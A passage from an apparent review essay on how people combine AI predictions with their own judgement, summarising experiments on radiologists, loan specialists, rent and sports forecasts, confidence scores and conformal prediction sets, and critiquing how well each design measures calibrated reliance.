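Professionals who see a model's probability usually have to combine it with their own judgement in their heads. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 radiologists did this with chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes), or with both. The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the histories.

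For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. Sixty-eight of the radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, which showed how the AI changed individual judgements.

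The AI separated healthy from sick patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUROC of 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's unaided one reached 0.88, so the radiologists' assessments added useful information. But when radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and combined them with their own judgment, they became no more accurate on average, even though their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical histories, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

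The average showed no change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI improved radiologists' judgements when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when it gave a mid-range probability. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition did worse. In Gans's model, ideal users never do worse by seeing more information, but these radiologists sometimes did.

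To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with a formula for updating beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from own information)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its output would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. With b = d = 1, and the AI's evidence measured *given what the radiologist already knows*, this is Bayes' rule. The radiologists departed from it in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information (b less than d), which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also showed *signal dependence neglect*, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own though both came largely from the same X-ray.

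Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray, judges from everything else that it is harmless, and estimates a 10% probability that the patient has the condition. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 40%. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the right answer is still 10%. Someone who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will count the shadow twice and raise the estimate to 23%. Giving the AI's evidence half as much weight limits the rise to 15%, which is still too high.

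According to the researchers' analysis, counting shared evidence twice can make the AI harmful, but automation neglect alone can't, because the user still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough. They conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and that many more would go to radiologists with the AI if people combined the evidence correctly.

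Inexperience and carelessness are unlikely explanations. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before, all studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. A newer AI might well change how many cases are worth automating, but it would not by itself stop people from counting shared evidence twice.

### Showing loan specialists less

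If people misuse a precise probability, a designer can give them a simpler signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 American loan specialists who averaged 12 years' experience. Each decided on 50 real applications from the lender Home Credit, ten in each of five conditions, and earned $0.10 for every correct decision. They saw the application alone, with an AI's probability of repayment, or with a message saying whether that probability was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

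| Signal shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| AI's probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The 50% message beat all the other conditions, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the full probability. The difference between seeing the probability and seeing no AI output was not statistically significant.

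A less informative signal can help because it corrects for the weight that people give their own impressions. A specialist with a poor impression of an applicant might reject them at a probability of 60% but approve them at 90%. The message "above 50%" covers both cases, and if the probabilities it covers are high enough on average, the specialist approves both. Similarly, "below 50%" can persuade someone with a good impression to turn down an applicant whose probability is 40%. The message is always true, so it corrects the bias without deceiving anyone. Users who follow Bayes' rule gain nothing from the less informative signal, and Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that these users should see the full probability.

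The results for 30% and 70% show that the choice of threshold matters. In theory, the best threshold is usually close to the point where the AI's probability alone would justify approval. Here that was 50%, because wrongly approving a loan and wrongly rejecting one cost the specialist the same. The researchers also estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist from their past decisions would add another 2.5 percentage points.

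However, the AI had every detail on the application, and these specialists' own impressions added nothing to its prediction. Following it every time would have given 82% correct decisions, compared with the 74% they reached with the best message. A simplified signal can hurt users who do know something extra more, because a fact that should reverse a decision when the AI is 55% confident may not be strong enough to reverse it at 95%. Dreyfuss and Hoong also note that a concurrent experiment on fact-checking found no benefit from simplifying the signal.

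Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. Whether a lender should encourage its staff to question the model or defer to it depends on how much they can add to its recommendations, and the staff may misjudge this.

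### Knowing one's own ability

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured how much this self-knowledge matters. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Half the faces belonged to people aged 16 to 19 and half to people aged 23 to 26. For 493 participants, half of the photographs came with a calibrated probability from an AI, and the researchers told these participants that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. The researchers used the photographs without AI help to measure each participant's ability, meaning how often they were right, and how well their confidence matched that ability.

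Without the AI, participants got 65.5% of the photographs right, and nearly 80% of participants were overconfident. On average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but 68% of those who used it would have done better by copying its answers.

People of low ability gained more from the AI, as other studies have found. At any given level of ability, people who judged their own accuracy well also gained more. An increase of one standard deviation in this self-calibration raised the benefit by 1.4 points, a fifth of the average effect. For people one standard deviation below average in ability, the estimates imply a gain of almost 10 points if their self-calibration is good and about 7 if it is poor. For people one standard deviation above average in ability, the gains are about 5 points and under 3.

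Overconfidence hurt participants most on photographs the AI got right, because they overrode it, while underconfidence hurt them most on photographs it got wrong, because they deferred to it.

Self-knowledge also affects how much AI narrows the gap between strong and weak performers. The gap in accuracy between participants at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without the AI and 3.9 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would have shrunk to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because weak performers were the worst judges of their own ability. This is a projection, since the researchers randomly assigned the AI but not the self-knowledge, and people who know their own limits may differ in other ways. But in the group that never saw the AI, better-calibrated people were no more accurate than others of the same ability, so the advantage seems to come from how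 they used the AI.

Their main measure compares only a person's average confidence with their average accuracy, so someone can score perfectly on it and still not know which faces to leave to the AI. For calibrated reliance, users need to estimate how reliable the model is on a particular case and how reliable they are themselves, then combine the two estimates in a way that allows for the evidence they share with the model. A confidence score or uncertainty band can supply only the estimate of the model's reliability. An organisation can work towards the rest by recording its staff's first judgements alongside the model's predictions and the outcomes, although in the card game an adjustment based on the records of 302 players improved decisions by only about 2 points.

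## Experiments with ranges around a numerical prediction

Many AI predictions are quantities, such as a rent or a crop yield, and a designer can show how reliable a prediction is by drawing a range around it. Most experiments have studied predictions of categories. A survey of the field, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), called uncertainty in numerical AI predictions under-explored and named one recent exception. Several researchers have since compared how people respond to the same prediction with and without a range.

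### What a range should change

Suppose a model predicts apartment rents. Half of its predictions have a typical error (standard deviation) of $80 and the other half $250. A user's own guesses have a typical error of $200, unrelated to the model's errors. The user gets the most accurate final estimate by giving the prediction a weight of

w = h² / (h² + m²)

where h is the user's typical error and m is the model's. This is the weight of advice described earlier, and it comes to 0.86 for the better predictions and 0.39 for the worse ones. A user who sees no range and knows only the model's average squared error should use 0.54 every time.

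| User | Weight when the range is narrow | Weight when it is wide | Average weight | Typical error of final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no range | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | $136 |
| Finds any range persuasive | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | $138 |
| Calibrated | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.63 | $122 |

The second and third users rely on the model equally on average, and more than the first, but only the calibrated user becomes more accurate. An experiment that reports only average reliance can't distinguish these two users, and most of the experiments below report little else.

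### Guessing rents in Cambridge

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from an apartment's floor area and number of bedrooms. Participants then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimate. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other four groups also saw a curve showing how likely each rent was: a narrow bell curve (standard deviation $80), a wide bell curve (standard deviation $250), a lopsided curve with a long tail of high rents, or a curve with two peaks and very little probability at the predicted rent.

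Of the five groups, the one without a curve finished furthest from the model's predictions, and the one with the narrow curve finished closest. Even a display that made the model look very unsure did not push people away from it. With the two-peaked curve, staying close to the prediction isn't necessarily a mistake, since a guess midway between two equally likely rents has the smallest expected squared error.

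The evidence is weak, with about 19 people per group. Differences between the groups in how far people's final estimates were from the model's fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and differences in how much people changed their estimates were not significant either (p = 0.17). These tests compare all five groups at once, so they don't show whether the narrow curve persuaded people more than the wide one. Each participant also saw only one kind of curve, so someone who saw a spread of $250 for every apartment had no narrower curve to compare it with.

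The experiment also could not show whether people were right to follow the model. The researchers drew the curves by hand instead of calculating them from the model's errors. The seven apartments in the main task were hypothetical. To award bonuses for accuracy, the researchers treated the model's prediction as the true rent, so a revised estimate that copied the prediction would have counted as perfect.

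Local knowledge made little difference to how close people's final estimates were to the model's predictions. The 67 participants who had lived in or around Cambridge made initial estimates that were closer to the predictions, but they adjusted them less. McGrath and colleagues concluded in 2020 that showing uncertainty is an effective way to persuade people to agree with a model. In the 2023 journal version, however, they recommend using such displays with caution and say the effects may depend on the user's expertise.

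### Twelve studies of advice with an interval

Much larger experiments also found that a range makes advice more persuasive. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned bonuses for accuracy. Participants made a prediction, such as the total points in an American football game, and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some saw only the guess, for example 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In ten of the studies, participants then chose which prediction to submit. Nine of these had them choose separately for each game or question, and one had them choose once for all games. In the other two studies, participants could revise their own number.

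| Prediction | Adviser | Change in following when the interval was added |
|---|---|---|
| Points in basketball games (3 studies) | Statistical model | +3.1, +6.3 and +7.1 percentage points |
| Hits in baseball games (4 studies) | Model in three, human in one | Model: −1.0, +0.9 and +2.3 points; human: +4.3 points |
| Points in football games (3 studies) | Statistical model | +3.8 and +2.7 points; weight of advice from 0.30 to 0.32 |
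| Covid-19 deaths in the United States | Statistical model | Weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Other people's preferences | Human | +5.8 points (75% interval), +6.0 points (95% interval) |

In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the adviser more often when a prediction came with an interval, and the increase was significant in seven. The typical increase was about 3 percentage points. Following the adviser more often was usually better, because the adviser's predictions were closer to the truth than the participants' own in every sports study with good advice, and participants still mostly kept their own.

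But in each of the ten sports studies, every game had an interval of the same width, such as 15 points either side of the guess, so the intervals could not help anyone choose which games to leave to the model. Gaertig and Simmons based these widths on past results, so they were reasonable on average, but like the fixed-width band described earlier, they had no discrimination.

Seeing an interval increased reliance on the model mainly among people whose own guess fell outside it. In the second basketball study, these people followed the model 42% of the time, compared with 21% for similar guesses when no interval was visible. For guesses inside the interval, the rise was only from 19% to 24%. The effect on outside guesses was significant in eight of the 11 studies that allowed this comparison. In the Covid study, people whose guess fell inside the interval gave the model less weight when they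 could see the interval (0.37 against 0.43), perhaps because it reassured them.

It makes sense for people to doubt their own guess when it falls outside an accurate interval, but participants did the same when the interval was inaccurate. One baseball study gave them random predictions from a human adviser, which were worse than their own. Adding an interval still raised the rate at which they followed the predictions from 31% to 35%, and from 46% to 59% when their own guess fell outside it. In another study, participants followed good advice about 8 points more often than random advice, so they had some sense of quality, but adding an interval had the same effect on both.

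Gaertig and Simmons also varied the width of the interval in the preferences study. An adviser might guess that 56 of 100 people preferred politics to sports, and add either a 75% chance that the number was between 50 and 62 or a 95% chance that it was between 46 and 66. Participants followed the advice equally often in both cases. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that how much uncertainty advisers communicate may matter less than whether they communicate any. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because both intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5. The second interval is wider because it is given a higher probability of containing the true number, so an ideal user would treat the two alike.

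The stated probabilities in that study were also wrong. The researchers set the adviser's guess equal to the true answer in 20% of cases, off by 5 in 40% and off by 11 in 40%. The 95% intervals extended 7 to 10 on either side of the guess, so they contained the true answer in only 60% of cases, as did the 75% intervals. Participants got no feedback, so they could not have found this out.

Advice that admits uncertainty may be more persuasive because it seems more accurate. In the same study, participants rated the accuracy of identical guesses at about 5.7 on a nine-point scale when they came with an interval, and about 5.4 when they didn't. Their ratings of their own guesses did not change. An interval may suggest that the adviser has thought about the problem properly. It may also reduce the error people imagine. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), citing earlier research in *Mixed Uncertainty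 in One View*, point out that people who see a single number don't treat it as certain but supply their own idea of the error. That imagined error may be larger than the real one.

### Hesitant advisers and uncertain advice

Designers sometimes leave ranges out for fear that users will lose confidence in the system. Gaertig and Simmons's earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), suggests that these designers are confusing the adviser's manner with the content of the advice. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons varied the two separately. An adviser could open with "I am not sure, but", or confidently give uncertain advice, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win or a range of 197 to 217 points for a basketball game.

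Participants rated the hesitant advisers worse, but they did not rate advice lower for including a range, and they rated a numerical probability above a flat prediction that a team would win. They were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice. More than 80% of people chose an adviser who gave an approximate probability over one who gave a flat prediction. The word "probably" did lower ratings, although "more likely" did not.

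Professionals with a schedule to fill may want a single number. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts tried a prototype that displayed the uncertainty in its forecasts. Only five of their 44 coded comments about this feature were positive, and the experts repeatedly questioned its practical use.

### Bands, dots and sample lines

The way uncertainty is drawn can change how much people rely on a prediction. In *Should I Follow this Model?*, Leffrang and Müller (2021) asked 79 first-year students to forecast how many hospital beds Covid-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks ahead in unnamed countries. The students then saw a model's forecast and could revise their own. The model's forecast appeared as a single line, a line with a shaded 95% band, or a line surrounded by 20 other possible paths drawn from the model. Each student saw all three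 displays, for different countries.

Compared with the single line, the shaded band made no detectable difference, but the 20 paths led students to change their forecasts less and end up about 45% further from the model's forecast. The researchers had expected both displays to make students follow the model more.

It is hard to say whether the students were wrong to hold back from following the model. Its median error was 10.9, well below the 17.7 of the students' first forecasts, which favours following it. But its mean error was slightly higher than theirs (33.2 against 31.5) because it sometimes missed badly. If students could recognise those cases from the spread of paths, they would have been right to follow the model less in them. The reported results are averages over all forecasts, so they do not show whether this happened.

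In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, Leffrang and Müller (2025) repeated their earlier comparison, this time with 239 people. They report a U-shaped relation between the displays and forecasting performance, and favour the shaded band. Workload may also matter. Their first paper describes an experiment on predicting water pipe failures, in which intervals raised people's reported trust when the task took little mental effort and lowered it when the task was demanding.

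Many people misread shaded bands. Some take the edges of a temperature band to be the day's high and low, and others assume that every value inside a band is equally likely. A *quantile dotplot* replaces probabilities with dots to count, for example 20 dots that each stand for a 5% chance. If three dots lie beyond a limit, the chance of exceeding it is 15%. *MetaExplorer* (2023), a paper on software for combining research results, reports that several evaluations found people draw better inferences from these dots than from intervals. Another option is to show possible outcomes one after another.

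*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared intervals, smooth curves, dotplots and sequences of sample outcomes, each with and without a line marking the average. The researchers expected the line to make people pay less attention to the uncertainty. If it does, an interface that prints its best guess in bold may also make users pay less attention to the range beside it.

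### The same uncertainty in a wider band

A designer who chooses to show a band must also decide how much probability it should cover. Fygenson and colleagues tested such bands in three experiments with 923 members of the public, who played the operator of an electricity grid in an area with a high risk of wildfire. Participants saw a wind speed forecast with a 50% band and decided whether to cut the power before the wind passed 50 miles per hour.

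A correct decision earned $0.05, cutting the power cost $0.02, and leaving it on in dangerous wind lost $0.10. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, cutting the power earns 0.05p − 0.02 dollars on average, and leaving it on earns 0.05(1 − p) − 0.10p. The two are equal at p = 0.35, so cutting the power is the better choice when p is higher.

People could do just as well on the experiment's forecasts by skipping the arithmetic and cutting the power whenever the band crossed the 50-mile line. The top edge of a 50% band leaves a 25% chance of a higher value, and the forecasts had a 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% chance of crossing the line. With a 95% band, the same rule would mean cutting the power at a chance of about 2.5%, which is far too cautious. Earlier experiments with this task found that people were more cautious with 95% bands than with 50% bands, even though the underlying forecasts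 were equally uncertain.

The 50% band works here because of the payoffs. If leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost $2.70 instead of $0.10, the best threshold would be 2.5%, and the 95% band would lead to the right decision. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) therefore warns against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage level from a single experiment.

Fygenson and colleagues were mainly interested in a second kind of uncertainty, which arises when a forecaster knows that the model leaves something out. A band doesn't show this because it is calculated on the assumption that the model is sound, which Gans's theory also assumes. The researchers added a label giving the forecasters' confidence as low or high, and participants took both the label and the band into account. Some versions that used colour, transparency or blur instead of words had similar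 effects.

### Intervals that are not uncertainty bands

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) also tested ranges, in a house-price experiment, but these were ranges of input features and did not show how uncertain the prediction was. They were part of *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how the inputs would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. Some participants saw a single alternative house that the model would value at €50,000 less, and others saw a range for each feature, such as the living area or the size of the garden. For the wheat model, an explanation of this kind might be that spreading 40 to 44 kilograms of nitrogen instead of 55 would lower the predicted yield by at least half a tonne. An uncertainty band of 5.3 to 7.5 tonnes shows where the yield at 55 kilograms will probably fall, and so how far the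 farmer can trust the prediction.

The 236 participants first estimated house prices with the AI's help. Those who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation. Later, participants decided for each house whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it, and the group with ranges chose the AI more often than the group with no explanation. That difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of each house's ten features, because every group then chose the AI most of the time. Röber and colleagues found significant differences only between the ranges and no explanation, not between the types of explanation, although they call the ranges superior.

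Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so relying more on the model probably helped them. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra trust was warranted, because they did not vary the model's accuracy.

### Which designs can detect selective reliance

To distinguish calibrated users from merely persuaded ones, an experiment needs to show each person predictions of differing reliability, with and without ranges, and compare those predictions with true answers that don't come from the model. It must also report reliance separately for narrow and wide ranges. The ranges must be accurate, because a person who follows inaccurate ones may look like a poor judge.

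| Experiment | Comparison without a range | Same person sees differing uncertainty | True answers independent of the model | Source of the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Drawn by hand |
| Gaertig and Simmons, sports studies | Yes | No, fixed width | Yes | Past results |
| Leffrang and Müller, first experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | The forecasting model |
| Fygenson and colleagues | No | Yes | Simulated to match the forecasts | Simulated forecasts |

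Fygenson and colleagues can measure whether people respond to the level of risk, but not how much the band helps compared with showing the forecast alone. Only Leffrang and Müller's design could measure both, but their analysis estimates a single average effect for each display. Splitting their results by the width of the band would show whether students became more cautious mainly about the more uncertain forecasts. They may instead have become more cautious about every forecast, much as participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* became more willing to follow both good and bad advice.

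## Experiments with confidence scores and sets of possible answers

When a question has one right answer, a display can give the probability that the model's answer is correct or list the answers that remain possible. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, reported an early experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half of the pilots, like blind users, knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, updated continuously. According to a presentation published by the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the display showed both the current confidence and how it had changed over time.

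The pilots who saw the system's confidence change had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. Pilots in the simulator could see the effects of a decision and correct it, whereas participants in most later experiments had to commit to an answer before learning whether it was right.

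### When reliance improves but accuracy does not

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each individual, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than that. They made a prediction, saw information from a model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. For half of the participants, this information included how many times out of ten the model was right about similar individuals. The researchers checked that these confidence figures were accurate and chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%.

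Participants who saw the model's confidence score switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no score switched about equally often at every level. The score had the same effect when participants had to decide, without seeing the model's prediction, whether to leave a case to it. Although the score made their reliance more selective, it did not make their final predictions more accurate.

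The likely reason is that the same cases were difficult for both people and the model. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Suppose that 50 of 100 cases are easy and 50 are hard. The model gets 48 of the easy cases and 27 of the hard ones right, while a person gets 39 and 26. A person who follows the model on the easy cases and their own judgement on the hard ones gets 48 + 26 = 74 right, one fewer than if they always followed the model. If the person could get 35 of the hard cases right alone, the same strategy would give 83 correct answers. But participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so a low score was not a good reason to prefer their own answer.

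The display could still have helped by persuading people to follow the model on the easy cases, but the possible gain was small. With the figures above, always following the model on these cases gives nine more correct answers than never following it. Switching to the model's answer in an extra fifth of disagreements would therefore add about two correct answers in 100. An experiment with 36 people in each group could easily miss an effect that small.

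Zhang and colleagues also tried to give people an advantage over the model. They gave half of the participants a model without access to marital status, the most informative attribute, and told them so in the instructions. This made no significant difference to how often participants switched or to the benefit of seeing the confidence score. The incomplete model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on a random sample), so knowing marital status gave participants little advantage.

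*Why not both?* (2023) reports that people gained from a model's help mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident. Researchers who record only the model's confidence, and not the person's, can therefore misjudge the effect of showing people the model's confidence.

### Confidence scores and track records

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied how 1,224 people used a model's overall accuracy and its confidence in each answer to predict whether someone at a real speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. The instructions gave the model's accuracy in earlier tests as 60% for some participants and 90% for others. The model's confidence in every prediction was between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for others. After 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had got either 55% or 95% of them right, and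 then made 20 more.

Before this feedback, higher confidence scores affected participants' beliefs more than their behavior. Among participants with the less accurate model, those who saw high scores rated its predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct. In the supplementary analysis by Rechkemmer and Yin, confidence explained 11% of the variance in these beliefs and 0.5% of the variance in switching. By contrast, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased belief by 2.7 points and switching by 5.5 points. After the feedback, the accuracy that participants had observed affected their reliance and reported trust more than the confidence scores did.

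This is weak evidence that people ignore confidence when deciding which answers to follow, because each participant saw either high scores or low ones, not both. Participants in the rent experiment also saw only one kind of display, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied confidence from case to case.

The scores were also poor guides. In three of the four models, confidence had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with being right, and some participants saw scores above 80% from a model that was right 55% of the time, so it made sense to rely on the model's track record. Participants who had been told a model was 90% accurate and then saw it get 55% right had good reason to doubt the 90% figure, despite Rechkemmer and Yin's warning that people may have relied too heavily on a record of only 20 predictions. A model that was really 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer out of 20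 right less than once in 10,000 times.

### An experiment that found a gain

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier results were mixed because the uncertainty information was often inaccurate. In their first experiment, 445 participants predicted incomes, credit risks or students' exam results. A third worked without AI, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and its uncertainty. Everyone completed 40 trials and learned after each one whether they had been right.

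To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded the model's probability for each copy. If small changes to an applicant's details changed the prediction a lot, the range of probabilities was wide. Before showing anything to participants, the researchers used the Brier score to compare the probabilities with the correct answers. The scores also helped them choose a single type of model over a combination of three, which scored worse.

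Participants who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and much smaller than the gain from seeing a prediction at all. Their confidence in their own answers also tracked their accuracy better. They took no longer to decide, so the improvement did not come from extra time.

The uncertainty information may not have been as accurate as Marusich and colleagues suggest. They report that the Brier score for a case almost perfectly indicated whether the model was right about it. But on a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is below 0.25 when the model's probability is on the correct side of 50% and above 0.25 when it is on the wrong side. The score would therefore separate right from wrong predictions even if the model were no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Calculating it also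 requires the correct answer, which people don't have when making a real decision. Marusich and colleagues say their method was meant for experiments and would not be suitable for deployment.

Participants had no information that the model lacked, and they could become more accurate just by following it more often, so the gain doesn't show that they found the model's mistakes. Only seven of the 148 people who saw the model's uncertainty were more accurate than the model, compared with two of the 150 who saw its prediction alone. A second experiment, with 600 participants, compared a needle with a dotplot, and a single probability with a spread of probabilities. Accuracy was about the same for all four displays.

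### Percentages and frequencies

The wording of a probability may matter more than its graphical form. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. After a first judgement, they saw an AI's answer, either alone or with its confidence in one of three forms. The first was the AI's original percentage, which averaged 88% although the AI got 80% of the cases right. The second was a corrected percentage, which averaged 80%. The third gave the corrected figure as a frequency. For a corrected confidence of 72%, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

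In Cao and colleagues' experiment, only participants who saw frequencies switched more often when the AI was more confident. Neither percentage had a detectable effect, even after the correction. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, which also used frequencies, did respond to confidence. But Cao and colleagues had only about a dozen people per display, and their test seems to have treated each person's decisions as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it was.

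None of the displays reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong and had contradicted their first answer, participants switched to its answer 44% of the time without a confidence score and between 50% and 61% of the time with one, though the differences were not significant. The AI's original confidence would have been little help in these cases anyway, since it was 94%, 82% and 64% for the three mistakes. The mistake it made with the most confidence was calling a cancer benign, and 86% of participants had recognised that cancer before seeing the AI's answer.

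### Knowing the average, or the probability of each option

A blind user who knows a model's average accuracy may still use the model poorly. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of patterns. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy, about 76%. Participants got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI was as accurate on these puzzles as the screen indicated, they would have done much better by copying it. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it. An explanation of the AI's answer, shown next, raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy.

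In a second experiment with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. One group worked without AI and got 24.6% right. The other four saw answers from an AI that was right on six puzzles in ten. One of these groups saw only the answers, while the other three also saw an explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The four groups with AI answers got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. The group that saw probabilities did best, but not significantly better than the other three.

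The researchers then calculated the effect of a policy that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability exceeded the second by a large enough margin, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This policy would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. It would have accepted 95.0% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 75.8% for participants, but corrected only 31.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for participants. Participants therefore did not fully use the information in the probabilities. The gain may be smaller on new puzzles, since the researchers worked out the policy after the experiment, from the same group's responses.

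A third experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each group again had 20 people, and ChatGPT-5 supplied answers that were right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
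| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw only its answer, but they also followed fewer of its correct answers. They seem to have become more sceptical in general, and ended up no more accurate. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people both correct mistakes and follow correct answers, and the group that saw them was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Readers can check an argument about a logic question step by step, but they can use a probability only to judge how much to doubt the answer.

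### How a model can give a set of answers

A model can list every answer that remains plausible instead of scoring just one. *Conformal prediction* builds these lists, called prediction sets, so that in the long run they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It works with any model that can score the possible answers, even if those scores are poorly calibrated.

Suppose a farmer photographs a diseased wheat leaf, and a model gives a probability for each of five diseases. To build 90% sets, a developer needs some photographs, say 19, that the model was not trained on and whose correct diagnosis is known. For each photograph, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct disease from 1. The result is a *non-conformity score*, which is high when the model gave the correct disease a low probability.

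The developer sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 18th, because 90% of (19 + 1) is 18. If that score is 0.85, the set for any new photograph includes every disease with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 91% to leaf rust, the set contains only leaf rust. If it gives 50% to septoria, 40% to tan spot and less than 15% to everything else, the set contains both, and its larger size signals more uncertainty.

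The method works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its correct disease is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. That score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the threshold, which would put the correct disease in the set.

### What the guarantee means for one case

The 90% is an average over new photographs and over possible choices of the 19 known ones, so the particular set on the farmer's screen may have a higher or lower chance of containing the correct disease. Suppose 80% of photographs are clear and their sets contain the correct disease 98% of the time, while the other 20% are blurred and their sets contain it only 58% of the time. The average is still 90%, but that figure would badly mislead a farmer with a blurred photograph. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that some applied papers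 make this mistake and describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

No method can guarantee 90% for every individual photograph without assumptions about how the data arise. Developers can aim for 90% within groups they choose in advance, such as clear and blurred photographs, but this takes more data. Even the overall average can be off when there are few known cases. With 19 known photographs, a farmer's long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around 90%. With 1,999, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points. The guarantee also depends on new photographs resembling the known ones, so it can fail when a new disease arrives or the farmer changes cameras.

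A set also does not show which of its answers is more likely. Suppose one spray saves €100 per hectare if the disease is septoria and nothing if it is tan spot, while another saves €60 in either case. If septoria has a probability of 50% and tan spot 40%, the second spray is better on average (€54 against €50). If the probabilities are 80% and 15%, the first is better (€80 against €57). The set is the same in both cases, so a farmer who has only the set cannot tell which spray is better on average, but could with calibrated probabilities.

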